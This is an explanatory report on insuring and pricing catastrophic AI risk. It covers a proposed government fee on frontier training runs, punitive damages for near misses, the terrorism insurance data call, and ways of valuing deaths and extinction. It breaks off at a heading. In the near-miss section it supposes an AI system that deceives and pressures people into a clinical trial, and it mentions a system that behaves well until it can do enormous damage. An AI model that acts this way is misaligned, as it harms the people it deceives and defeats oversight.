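# Pricing AI Disaster Scenarios: Cost Estimates, Forecasting Markets and Expert Judgement

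## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

The AI Disaster Insurance Program is a proposed US government scheme that would charge developers of very large AI models, in advance, for the risk of disasters they could not pay for afterwards. Cristian Trout set it out in a short workshop paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). A public agency would estimate the cost of each disaster scenario on a list, a paid survey of experts would supply the probabilities, and the two would be multiplied to give the charge. The proposal draws on the arrangements Congress made for nuclear power in 1957, and is part of a wider debate among lawyers, economists and insurers about who should bear the cost of the worst accidents AI could cause.

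### The judgment-proof problem

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury. This compensates victims and gives companies a reason to be careful. A firm that expects to pay for the harm it does will spend more on prevention as long as each extra dollar saves more than a dollar in expected damages.

This reasoning fails when a developer cannot pay the damages it would owe. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Suppose a developer could raise $100 billion from its assets and insurance. A disaster costing $200 billion would bankrupt it, as would one costing $16 trillion, and it would lose the same $100 billion either way. If p is the probability of a disaster, L the loss and A the most the developer can pay, society's expected loss is p × L, but the developer's expected bill is only p × A whenever L exceeds A. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*,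 points out that a developer in this position has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm might get.

Buying insurance raises A, but not by much on this scale. In the podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil put the largest current policies at around $10 billion. US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so the host, Daniel Filan, calculated that such a policy would cover about a thousand deaths.

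Extinction is the extreme case, because it would leave no plaintiff, court or defendant. Weil calls it "practically non-compensable", along with disasters that would stop the legal system from working and those, such as a million deaths, that would cost more than any company and its insurers could pay. Weil writes in the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from scenarios where compensation would not be feasible. If that is right, ordinary damages don't account for most of the expected harm.

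Overconfidence makes the problem worse. A companion paper, Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), suggests that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, a form of what economists call the winner's curse. Having to pay before a disaster influences such a company in a way that a remote threat of lawsuits does not.

The government already acts as an unpaid insurer of last resort, because it cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry collapse or to leave disaster victims without relief. Companies can therefore take risks at its expense. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from their policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that airlines and builders could then no longer meet the insurance conditions in their bank loans, which grounded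 flights and halted major construction projects until a federal program brought insurers back. Trout argues that if the public will carry such risks anyway, it should charge for them.

### Expected loss, premiums and taxes

Disutility is how bad an outcome is for society. Analysts usually put it in money, and count deaths and other harms as well as property. Expected loss is the disutility of each scenario multiplied by its probability, summed over all the scenarios:

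Expected loss = p₁D₁ + p₂D₂ + … + pₙDₙ

An insurance premium starts from the same sum, and the insurer adds its running costs and usually something for uncertainty. An indemnity fee is the price of an indemnity, which is a promise to bear another party's losses or liabilities. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a charge equal to the harm an activity does to outsiders. A carbon tax is the usual example.

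Trout describes the program both as insurance and as a Pigouvian tax, and the better description depends on the scenario. If a disaster costs a few hundred billion dollars, the government could compensate the victims, and the fee resembles a premium. Insurance can't cover extinction because the government couldn't pay compensation either, as Trout concedes in a footnote. In that case the fee can work only as a tax, by making dangerous projects more expensive beforehand.

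The probabilities could come from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. If a contract pays $1 when a certain dam fails this year and trades at 3 cents, traders as a group put the chance of failure at about 3%. Someone who thinks the true chance is 10% can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. But the exchange has to be able to settle the contract, and traders have to expect to be alive to collect.

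### How the program would work

The program would begin by assigning liability for catastrophic AI accidents. In the companion paper, Trout argues that developers should be liable whether or not they were careless (strict liability), and that they should be the only party victims can sue (exclusive liability). Their liability would be capped, and they would have to carry private insurance for it. Trout doubts that a cap far above about $200 billion would make anyone more careful, and expects premiums to be prohibitive without a cap. The government program deals with risks beyond what private insurers can cover.

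Any developer training a model above a threshold of effective compute would have to participate. Effective compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, multiplied by an algorithmic efficiency factor that a government agency would estimate. The developer would owe a fee for each training run that depends on the run's effective compute.

An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would choose the disaster scenarios and estimate the disutility of each. Developers would learn from this choice which dangers they will pay for, and so which ones are worth reducing. In Trout's diagram of the program, putting costs on the scenarios also creates a market for forecasting them, though not an exchange. Trout calls the regime market-based because "private actors compete to provide the most well-informed risk-estimations", and the government pays for the estimates.

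Those answers would come from a regular survey, perhaps every year, and the fee scale would stay fixed until the next one. Trout's sample question is how likely disaster D is within time frame t, for an AI trained on compute x. Most respondents would be independent experts, but developers would answer too. A company that skipped the latest survey could not train a new frontier model until it took part in another. Respondents would be paid using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a rule that rewards answers more common than respondents predicted, so they could be paid without waiting to see whether a disaster happens.

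Developers have a reason to understate the danger, since they pay the fee. Trout suggests that the government could either make the survey payments large enough to outweigh the saving from a lower fee, or leave a developer's answers out of the calculation of its own fee. Under the second option, a developer that understates the risk lowers only its competitors' fees. The plan also includes heavy fines for collusion and modest rewards for whistleblowers.

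Trout prefers a survey to the agency's own probability estimates mainly because developers know far more about their systems than an agency could learn by inspecting them, at least at a reasonable cost. A survey also lets a company report what its private test results imply for the risk without handing over the results. Trout argues only that a survey is better than agency estimates and inspections, and does not consider prediction markets.

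### Returning the money to safety research

Trout would spend part of the revenue on research that helps developers reduce the risks, and with them the fees. Safety research is a public good: every developer can use the results, including those that paid nothing, so each has a reason to wait for the others to fund it. Trout's answer is quadratic funding (the paper calls it Quadratic Financing), a matching rule that Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl published in 2019. Developers contribute to whichever projects they like, and the government tops up each project until its total equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions:

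Total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If one developer gives $4 million to a project, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million. The rule favors projects that many developers find useful. But a single developer could gain by posing as four, and developers could gain by trading contributions to each other's projects, so Trout asks for defenses against both. Collusion would be easy to arrange among so few frontier companies, though perhaps the small number would also make it easy to notice.

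### A worked fee

Trout's paper contains no numerical example, so the figures below are illustrative and are not estimates of any real risk. Suppose the agency lists two scenarios for a training run. One is an AI failure that knocks out major online services and costs $20 billion. The other is a catastrophe that costs $16 trillion, a loss on the scale of a severe pandemic.

| Scenario | Cost | Probability | Share of fee |
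|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | $20 billion | 2% | $0.4 billion |
| Pandemic-sized loss | $16 trillion | 0.01% | $1.6 billion |
| Total | | | $2.0 billion |

The developer with $100 billion could pay for the outage in full, so ordinary liability already exposes it to that $0.4 billion. For the larger disaster, its expected bill under ordinary liability is 0.01% of $100 billion, or $10 million, while the expected loss to society is $1.6 billion. The fee makes up the difference. With the fee in place, a safeguard that halved the chance of the larger disaster would be worth $0.8 billion to the developer, provided the survey respondents believed it would work.

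Four-fifths of the fee comes from the scenario people know least about. If the respondents put that scenario's probability at 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the fee would rise to $16.4 billion, and at 0.001% it would fall to $0.56 billion. Informed people could hold any of these three views, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to show which is right. The size of the fee therefore depends on the forecasts, whatever the merits of the legal design.

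Another difficulty is deciding what the fee should measure. A carbon tax works because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. In the interview with Filan, Weil argues that AI has no such unit, since two models of the same size can carry very different risks depending on how careful their developers were. Trout's sample question mentions only compute, and a fee scale based on such answers would charge careful and reckless developers the same amount for runs that use the same amount of compute. Trout refers to each developer's "individualized" fee, which suggests that the survey would also ask about particular companies, but the paper does not explain how. Without questions about particular companies, the program would repeat a fault that Trout finds in its main precedent.

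### The nuclear precedent

The precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which the US government limits the liability of nuclear power companies and promises to indemnify them. Reactor operators pay a yearly fee for this indemnity. Federal regulations (eCFR) set the fee at $6 to $30 per thousand kilowatts of a reactor's licensed thermal capacity, depending on how much indemnity the government provides, with a minimum of $100. A reactor with 3,000 megawatts of thermal capacity would owe between $18,000 and $90,000 a year.

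Under that formula, the fee does not depend on how well the operator runs the plant, so better training or a second backup generator would not change it. Trout concludes that the fee could have encouraged care only in the choice of maximum power when a company designed the reactor, and therefore wants a fee based on risk.

Federal indemnity has also shrunk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote in a report to Congress that its indemnity obligations had "effectively been eliminated" for large reactors, because the industry now provides so much of the cover itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current layers of cover. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors pay up to $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to $15.5 billion, or about $16.3 billion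 with a surcharge. Congress would have to decide how to handle any costs above that.

No US accident has gone past the first layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to about $71 million in payments, in current dollars. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while the US limit for a similar accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the gap a subsidy to nuclear power, while supporters answer that victims get a secure source of money that a normal lawsuit might not provide. For AI the gap could be far wider, since the $16 trillion loss in the example above is about a thousand times what the nuclear layers provide for one accident.

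In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI, arguing that capping liability makes sense only if the purpose is to compensate victims. Regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so it matters less that its owner escapes part of the risk. But nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so Weil wants developers to bear the risk of extreme losses themselves or through private insurers. This objection is strong against a cap with only a token fee for the risk above it, but weaker against Trout's version, which would charge developers for that risk, as long as the price is roughly right.

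### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would still rely mainly on the courts but change what they can award. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the developer would pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked, in addition to compensation for the actual harm.

Weil gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial that deceives and pressures people into taking part. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion. Split among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

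The arithmetic is the same as in Trout's fee, but the two schemes differ in who estimates the probability and when. Weil accepts that the probability is hard to estimate, but argues that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly. A jury decides after a particular system has failed in a particular way, which gives it some evidence of how dangerous the system was. An agency writing rules, or an expert answering a survey, has to judge earlier and with less evidence. Liability also leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which have most of the expertise, and gives them a reason to look for new precautions instead of following a checklist.

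Trout has several objections. This use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. Smaller harms that reliably point to an uninsurable risk may be hard to find. Courts' estimates would probably be ad hoc and vary widely from case to case, and a developer who can't predict them might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research. Weil concedes that courts now require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards that are a large multiple of the compensation. The multiple is 200 in the clinical trial example. Weil answers that legislation could change the rules.

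To my mind the more serious limit is one that Weil raises in *Your AI Breaks It?*: the scheme needs near misses.

The threat of punitive damages works only if warning shots are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are only 10, the limit is 10 times that loss. With an insurable limit of $10 billion, that means $10 trillion in the first case and $100 billion in the second. A system that behaves well until it can do enormous damage might give no warning, and developers who expected that would have little to fear from the courts. The clearest advantage of Trout's fee is that it does not depend on warning shots, although courts have the advantage of looking at what a particular developer actually did.

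The two approaches overlap, because Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. Developers would then face some of the cost before any harm occurred. A Harvard College (2026) notice for Weil's February 2026 talk lists this requirement alongside strict liability and punitive damages.

### Later versions

In 2024 Trout proposed that the government indemnify developers without an insurer in between, so that it could influence their incentives itself. In 2026 Trout and colleagues described an arrangement in which private insurers and a mutual (an insurer owned jointly by the AI developers) would take the first losses, and the government would cover losses beyond that. In return, the government could demand security measures, transparency and premium contributions. It could also give insurers summary scores from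 classified tests of AI models, which no private evaluator could produce. Trout and colleagues warn against copying the federal terrorism insurance program. They call it a straight subsidy, and there is some evidence that it has encouraged risk-taking.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) rates a government backstop as having the highest capacity of the available options but the weakest near-term political prospects, because no large, correlated AI loss has yet forced governments to act. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop on the Price-Anderson model and introduce it in stages.

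Trout has also reopened the question of where the probabilities should come from. In *Cristian Trout*, a project description for the MATS research fellowship, Trout proposes a federal backstop for AI disasters costing more than about $10 billion and calls forecasting the losses the critical challenge in designing a good one. The project would probably modify existing tools, and the description names prediction markets and peer prediction, the family of survey rules that includes the Bayesian Truth Serum. It also leaves open a version without risk pricing, in which the government would require security measures in exchange for its cover.

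## How can the cost of a disaster that has never happened be estimated?

Trout would have a government agency estimate how bad each disaster scenario would be, but does not explain how. One existing exercise offers a partial method. Every year, the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack to insurers, who must calculate how much they would have to pay. Their estimates cover only insured damage. Economists have other ways to value deaths, lost output and harms with no market price. These methods become less reliable as the disaster gets larger, and for human extinction the published and standard values differ by a factor of more than 100.

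### The terrorism insurance data call

The exercise is part of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program of 2002, which brought insurers back to terrorism cover after the September 11 attacks. Insurers must offer this cover, and the government helps pay for very large losses. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) sets out the rules. An insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant types of insurance. Once the industry's insured losses for the year exceed $200 million, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above its deductible. Neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible pays for losses beyond $100 billion a year.

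Insurers normally use past claims to price a risk. The United States has had too few large terrorist attacks for that, so the Treasury asks insurers about hypothetical ones in an annual survey called the data call.

The department's Federal Insurance Office writes a new scenario each year (Federal Register, 2026). Each insurer applies the scenario to the policies it had in force on the date of the imaginary attack. It then reports its total loss and how that loss would be divided among its policyholders, itself, its reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and the government.

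The answers go to Insurance Services Office, a private statistics company, which passes them to the Treasury as totals or without names. The Treasury can simply add them up, because each insurer reports a different part of the same loss. The agency in Trout's program would have to average conflicting opinions from its survey of experts.

Participation has been mandatory since 2017, except for insurers with less than $10 million of relevant premiums. In 2026 the larger domestic insurers that responded accounted for at least 99.7% of that group's premiums. The figure for small insurers was at least 74.1%, but the Treasury does not ask them the scenario question. The U.S. Treasury's *Supporting Statement* (2025) lists about 1,015 expected respondents: 90 large insurers, 200 small ones, 100 foreign ones and 625 captives (insurers that companies set up to cover their own risks). Excluding the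 small insurers, about 815 would be asked the scenario question.

The survey is cheap. According to the same filing, it costs insurers about $3.5 million a year in labor and the government about $473,000. Both figures cover the full survey, which also collects data on premiums, policies and reinsurance. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), who want the government to run a similar exercise for AI, put spending on the whole terrorism program at $4 million to $7 million a year.

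### The 2026 scenario

The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a hypothetical terrorist attack on June 10, 2025. Terrorists seize a fully fueled cargo jet leaving Dulles airport and blow it up about 70 meters above Ashburn, Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centers in the world. The blast is equivalent to 10 tons of TNT and hits everything within 500 meters, including eleven data centers and an energy substation. At the same time, the group uses malware it planted earlier to shut down all US operations of a large cloud computing provider.

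The form also gives insurers the assumptions to use. Buildings within 100 meters collapse, those between 100 and 300 meters away suffer 50% property damage, and those between 300 and 500 meters away suffer 25%. Among insured workers in the area, 40% die. Cloud services return a quarter at a time, after 18 hours, 36 hours, three days and seven days. Insurers allow for customers' own backups and leave out ransom payments, legal liability and regulatory fines.

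An insurer therefore applies the stated damage to its own policies, which it knows better than anyone else does. It doesn't have to judge how well a data center withstands a blast, or how fast engineers could restore a cloud provider. Whoever writes the scenario makes those hard guesses, and they affect the result. If the scenario had allowed two weeks for the recovery, the losses would have been larger. Whoever writes an AI scenario would likewise have to decide how many systems fail, for how long, and how many people die.

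The previous two scenarios were an attack in Newark and a car bomb containing radioactive cesium in Atlanta. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Atlanta scenario at the start of its model of scenario writing, and the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024) gives the results. The totals below add up the answers from large, foreign and captive insurers.

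| Data call | Scenario | Insured loss | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Radioactive car bomb, Atlanta | $10.1 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 2025 | Terrorist attack, Newark | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 2026 | Plane and cyberattack, Ashburn | $14.6 billion | $4.8 billion |

Nearly nine-tenths of the Ashburn total comes from the cyberattack and only about $1.6 billion from damaged property and injured workers. For the cyber figure, the form requires each insurer to choose whichever large cloud provider would cause it the greatest loss. Different insurers may have chosen different providers, so the sum probably overstates the loss from any single outage. But the sum also leaves out small insurers and liability claims, which makes it lower.

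None of these figures accounts for likelihood. The Treasury asks only what insurers would lose if the attack happened. If the chance of the Ashburn attack were 1% a year, the expected insured loss would be $146 million a year, and at 0.01% it would be $1.46 million.

U.S. Treasury staff estimated the probability of large cyber losses by running a commercial model of cyberattacks 10,000 times on a set of policies resembling those that insurers had reported. For a ransomware worm that spreads through a common operating system, the model gives a 1% chance in any year of losses of at least $3.3 billion, and a 0.1% chance of at least $49.2 billion. Those percentages depend on the model's assumptions about attackers, because there haven't been enough similar attacks to check them against.

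### How much of the harm insurers see

A far larger figure, $240.8 billion, comes from a hypothetical attack on a nuclear power plant. Carpenter and colleagues mention it while describing the data call, but it came from the U.S. Treasury, not from insurers. The Treasury ran a commercial terrorism model on Indian Point, a closed plant north of New York City, as if it were still operating. In the scenario, attackers disable the safety systems, and 15% to 20% of the plant's radioactive material escapes over several days while the wind blows south. The $240.8 billion is the damage to other people's property. The model also estimates that 391,740 workers would be injured and 24 would die immediately.

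Insurers would pay only a small part of the cost, so a survey of their own losses alone would have missed most of it. Many property policies exclude nuclear contamination, and the nuclear industry's layers of liability cover then totalled about $16.1 billion. Insurance for injured workers would pay about $5.1 billion, or roughly $13,000 for each injury.

The insured share can be small in real events too. The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 cost an estimated $4 billion, of which insurers paid about $60 million, or 1.5%. *Business Blackout* (2015), published by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, also found a large gap in a hypothetical attack on the US power grid. Hackers cut off electricity to 93 million people, the economy loses $243 billion and insurers pay $21.4 billion.

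This is a serious problem for an AI version of the data call. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. If that became standard, insurers could truthfully report a small loss for a disaster that ruined thousands of businesses. An agency could instead ask them to estimate the total damage, but insurers have less of an advantage in estimating losses they don't cover.

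Lloyd's has also required its underwriters to estimate their losses from set disaster scenarios since the 1990s. Carpenter and colleagues prefer the Treasury's version because the government can compel nearly the whole market to answer. They count 57 firms in the Lloyd's exercises in 2023, compared with an estimated 700 or more in the 2017 data call. Wide participation makes the total of insured losses more complete, but that total still leaves out uninsured damage.

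### Putting a value on deaths

US agencies put a dollar figure on deaths by using the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying that year. Together they receive an extra $10 million a year, and the added risk causes one death a year on average. Economists say these workers value a statistical life at $10 million. Most estimates come from wages in dangerous jobs or from surveys that ask people what they would pay for a little more safety. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was $13.7 million.

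The name "value of a statistical life" is misleading, because the figure is a price for small changes in risk. Few people would accept certain death for $10 million, and few could pay that much to avoid it. The figure works well for a guardrail that saves one unknown driver out of millions. For a disaster, an agency multiplies it by the expected number of deaths, so at $10 million each, a million deaths come to $10 trillion. Adding the victims' lost wages would count them twice, because people already consider their future income when they decide what their safety is worth.

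Lost output is easier to define. Economists compare what the economy produced, or would produce, with what it would have produced without the disaster. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers combined the two methods in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (2020), an estimate for the United States alone:

| Type of harm | Cost |
|---|---|
| Lost output | $7.6 trillion |
| Deaths | $4.4 trillion |
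| Long-term damage to health | $2.6 trillion |
| Mental health | $1.6 trillion |

More than half of the $16 trillion in the worked example above is harm that economic output figures leave out. Cutler and Summers assumed 625,000 deaths at $7 million each. The US death toll later passed 1.1 million, and at $10 million each the deaths alone would cost $11 trillion. The $16 trillion is an early estimate for a real disaster, and a different death toll and value of life would change it by trillions.

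### Harms without a market price

Some harms have no market price, and no wage premium from which to infer one. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989, economists working for the state asked American households what they would pay to prevent another such spill. The median answer was about $31, which multiplied by the number of households gave $2.8 billion. Economists could in principle use this method, called contingent valuation, to estimate the cost of a loss of privacy or of free elections.

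The main weakness of asking people what they would pay to prevent a disaster is that their answers barely change with the size of the harm. In one experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. An agency that asked the public about AI disasters could get much the same figure for a thousand victims as for a million.

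Another approach is to rate harms without converting them to money. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 AI risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), using a scale defined for ten areas of harm. The "substantial" level covers 1 to 99 casualties, or a financial loss of $1 million to $100 million. The "severe" level extends to a million deaths, or a loss of $10 billion.

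Such a scale lets experts compare a blackout with a rigged election, but a pricing agency couldn't turn it into a fee, because that would require a consistent exchange rate between casualties and dollars. The top of the "substantial" level ranks 99 casualties with a $100 million loss, or about $1 million per casualty. The top of the "severe" level ranks a million deaths with a $10 billion loss, or $10,000 per death. At the usual value of a statistical life, a million deaths would be a thousand times worse than a $10 billion loss. The scale's designers didn't need a consistent rate because they were sorting risks.

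### Past disasters as yardsticks

Trout lists several past losses that at least show which estimates are plausible. The NotPetya malware attack of 2017 cost roughly $10 billion worldwide. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, costing tens of billions of dollars. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, or about $59 billion in 2024 dollars by the Treasury's count. The $20 billion cost of the outage in the worked example is therefore ordinary for a large computer failure.

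Even for a disaster that has happened, the total cost depends on what is counted. For Fukushima, the U.S. Treasury cites $191 billion by January 2017 for decontamination and compensation, about twice the Congressional Research Service figure for damage to the public. The Treasury also finds that its nuclear model gives far more casualties than real accidents have caused, and it warns against treating the model's results as firm estimates.

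Estimates vary even more for events that have not happened. In 2023, Lloyd's and Cambridge published a scenario in which hackers disrupt a major payments system. The estimated loss to the world economy over five years ranges from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion across three versions of the scenario, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion.

Few dollar figures have yet been published for AI disasters. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) collects 12 scenarios from the literature in which people lose control of an AI system. It charts them by severity and by how hard they would be to stop, using economic impact as a stand-in for both. The least serious group falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event. The next group does great damage but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost. The last is extinction. The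 playbook gives no likelihoods. Economic impact is also a rough measure of how hard an event is to stop, since a very costly event can be over in a week.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts with the steps of an attack. Its nine risk models link an AI system's scores on two hacking benchmarks to factors such as how often attacks succeed and how many targets they reach. Human experts and language models simulating experts supplied the estimates. An agency could update such estimates whenever a stronger AI model appeared, which it could not do with a list of past losses.

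Carpenter and colleagues concede that AI catastrophes, unlike a bomb in one city, might be global and might trigger one another, but argue that an AI-designed weapon or cyberattack would still destroy the kinds of things insurers know how to value. This argument is convincing for an outage or a damaged power grid, but much weaker for a permanent loss of control, because the disasters used for comparison all ended and left an economy that could pay for repairs.

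### Extinction

The standard method gives an enormous figure for extinction. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, about 700 times the world's annual output. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then cost $80 billion:

8,000,000,000 × $10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = $80 billion

A one-in-a-million chance of extinction gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and the calculation assumes that each would pay $10 to remove it. The value of a statistical life was designed for small individual risks like this one, so using it here is more reasonable than it may seem.

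But the $10 million comes from Americans, whose average income is about six times the world average. If the value of a life rises in line with income, the total falls to about $13 quadrillion. The calculation also fails at higher probabilities, because it implies that people facing a 10% risk would each pay $1 million to remove it, which is more than most of them have. And it counts only what people would pay for their own survival, leaving out their concern for their children, the end of every culture and institution, and all the people who would have lived later. The first two problems make the figure too high, while these omissions make it too low.

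Richard Posner, a US judge and legal scholar, used a much lower number in *Catastrophe* (2004), putting the cost of extinction at $600 trillion, or about $100,000 for each person then alive. The figure was deliberately cautious, and Posner doubted that the usual values of life apply to very small risks. The book applies it to a particle accelerator that some physicists speculated had a very remote chance of destroying the Earth. If that chance was one in ten million a year, the expected cost was $60 million a year, enough to matter when deciding whether the experiments were worth doing.

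In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones asks what people alive today would pay to reduce their own chance of dying, rather than pricing extinction as a lump sum. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output per head. Spread over the 10 or 20 years in which the danger might arise, that would justify spending 5% to 10% of income each year, if the spending worked. Jones then allows for the possibility that the spending works badly, and still finds that at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most versions of the model. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3% from COVID-19.

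Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley leave future generations out of the main calculation in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They argue that a democratic government can't ask citizens to pay more for the far future than they are willing to, but that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending far more than governments do now. They suggest that precautions costing up to $400 billion could lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over a decade. If the catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans, a 0.1-point reduction would save an average of 330,000 lives, worth $3.3 trillion at $10 million each.

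Both papers estimate the value of a given reduction in risk, which doesn't require a price for the end of the world. Trout's fee does require one, because it multiplies the full cost of each scenario by its probability. For small probabilities, the two approaches give similar answers. At a probability of 1%, the $80 quadrillion figure would produce a fee of $800 trillion, which no one could pay, so it would amount to a ban.

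### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A deeper difficulty, which the economist Martin Weitzman found while studying climate change, is that the expected loss can be infinite. This can happen when a disaster ten times larger is only ten times less likely. For example, if a $10 billion loss has a 1% chance, a $100 billion loss a 0.1% chance, a $1 trillion loss a 0.01% chance, and so on, each adds $100 million to the expected loss. If there is no limit to the size of the loss, the total is infinite. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. For a simple power law, where the chance of a loss greater than x is proportional to x^−α, the expected loss is finite only if α is greater than 1.

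*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows that the expected value of an extra dollar in the future can be infinite, even when the expected loss in money is finite. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. In a common economic model, an extra dollar is worth C^−η to a person who consumes C, where η measures aversion to risk, so the dollar's value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. We also have limited data about rare events, and the resulting uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary makes extreme outcomes more probable in the model. Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up almost everything today to have slightly more in the worst possible future.

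William Nordhaus replied that the theorem requires both a very fat tail and the assumption that zero consumption is infinitely bad. People don't act as if they believe the second part, or they would spend unlimited sums to prevent tiny risks from asteroids. Robert Pindyck pointed out that the result is no longer infinite if the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit, and that thin tails can then justify as much spending as fat ones. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange objected that an infinite value for the first extra dollar does not imply an infinite total willingness to pay, because the value of a further dollar falls once society has saved something for the worst case.

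These replies are good reasons to reject an infinite price, but they are less useful for finding a reliable finite one. Weitzman had already accepted that some limit was necessary, and suggested something like a value of a statistical life for civilization as a whole. The estimate then depends heavily on that limit. An agency with a finite list of scenarios would never face an infinite sum, but it would have a milder version of the same problem, because the worst scenario could outweigh all the others.

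### Who should choose the value?

The table shows how much power Trout's plan gives the agency that sets the costs. Each row is a possible way to value extinction, and the last column is the resulting charge if forecasters agree that its chance is one in a million.

| Method | Cost of extinction | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million for everyone alive | $80 quadrillion | $80 billion |
| The same, adjusted for world income | $13 quadrillion | $13 billion |
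| $10 million for each US resident | $3.4 quadrillion | $3.4 billion |
| Posner's estimate | $600 trillion | $600 million |
| A cap at the early estimate for COVID-19 | $16 trillion | $16 million |

The charge varies by a factor of 5,000 even if everyone agrees on the probability of a disaster. Developers would lobby for the lowest charge in the table, and opponents of AI could use the highest to stop development without a vote on it.

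US climate policy shows how much a government can change such an estimate. The Obama administration put the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at about $50. The first Trump administration cut this to between $1 and $7, mainly by leaving out damage in other countries and giving less weight to the future. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raised it to $190 in 2023, and in 2025 the second Trump administration told agencies to stop using the figure except where the law required it. The value of a statistical life has been steadier but has also been disputed. In 2003 the EPA dropped an analysis that valued people over 70 at 37% less than younger adults, after protests against what critics called the "senior death discount".

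Part of the reason may be that many agencies use the value of a statistical life for many purposes. A government that lowered it to help AI developers would also weaken the case for safer roads. This is a reason to use the existing figure for AI deaths and to let Congress decide openly whether to count foreigners and future generations. These are questions about whom the government serves, and experts on AI or insurance have no special authority to answer them.

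A cap on severity would keep the fee payable, and disagreement over whether a probability is one in a million or one in ten million would no longer change the fee by tens of billions of dollars. But with a cap of $16 trillion, a developer would pay the same for a given chance of extinction as for an equal chance of a severe pandemic, so it would have no financial reason to spend more on preventing extinction. This is the judgment-proof problem with a higher limit on damages. If the cap is low enough to make the fee workable, the government would need another way to address the risk of extinction, such as safety requirements that developers can't pay to avoid.

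## Why would a price on disasters create a market for forecasts, and has one appeared?

If a fee were based on the expected cost of a $1 trillion disaster, each tenth of a percentage point of probability would add $1 billion to it. Developers, insurers and governments would therefore all have a reason to pay for estimates, though only some of them would want accurate ones. Hurricane insurance shows that a market for disaster forecasts can grow large, but that it may take a ruinous loss to start one. For AI, a small market has appeared around failures that insurers can test for, such as chatbot errors, but there is little sign yet of one for catastrophes.

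### What a better estimate is worth

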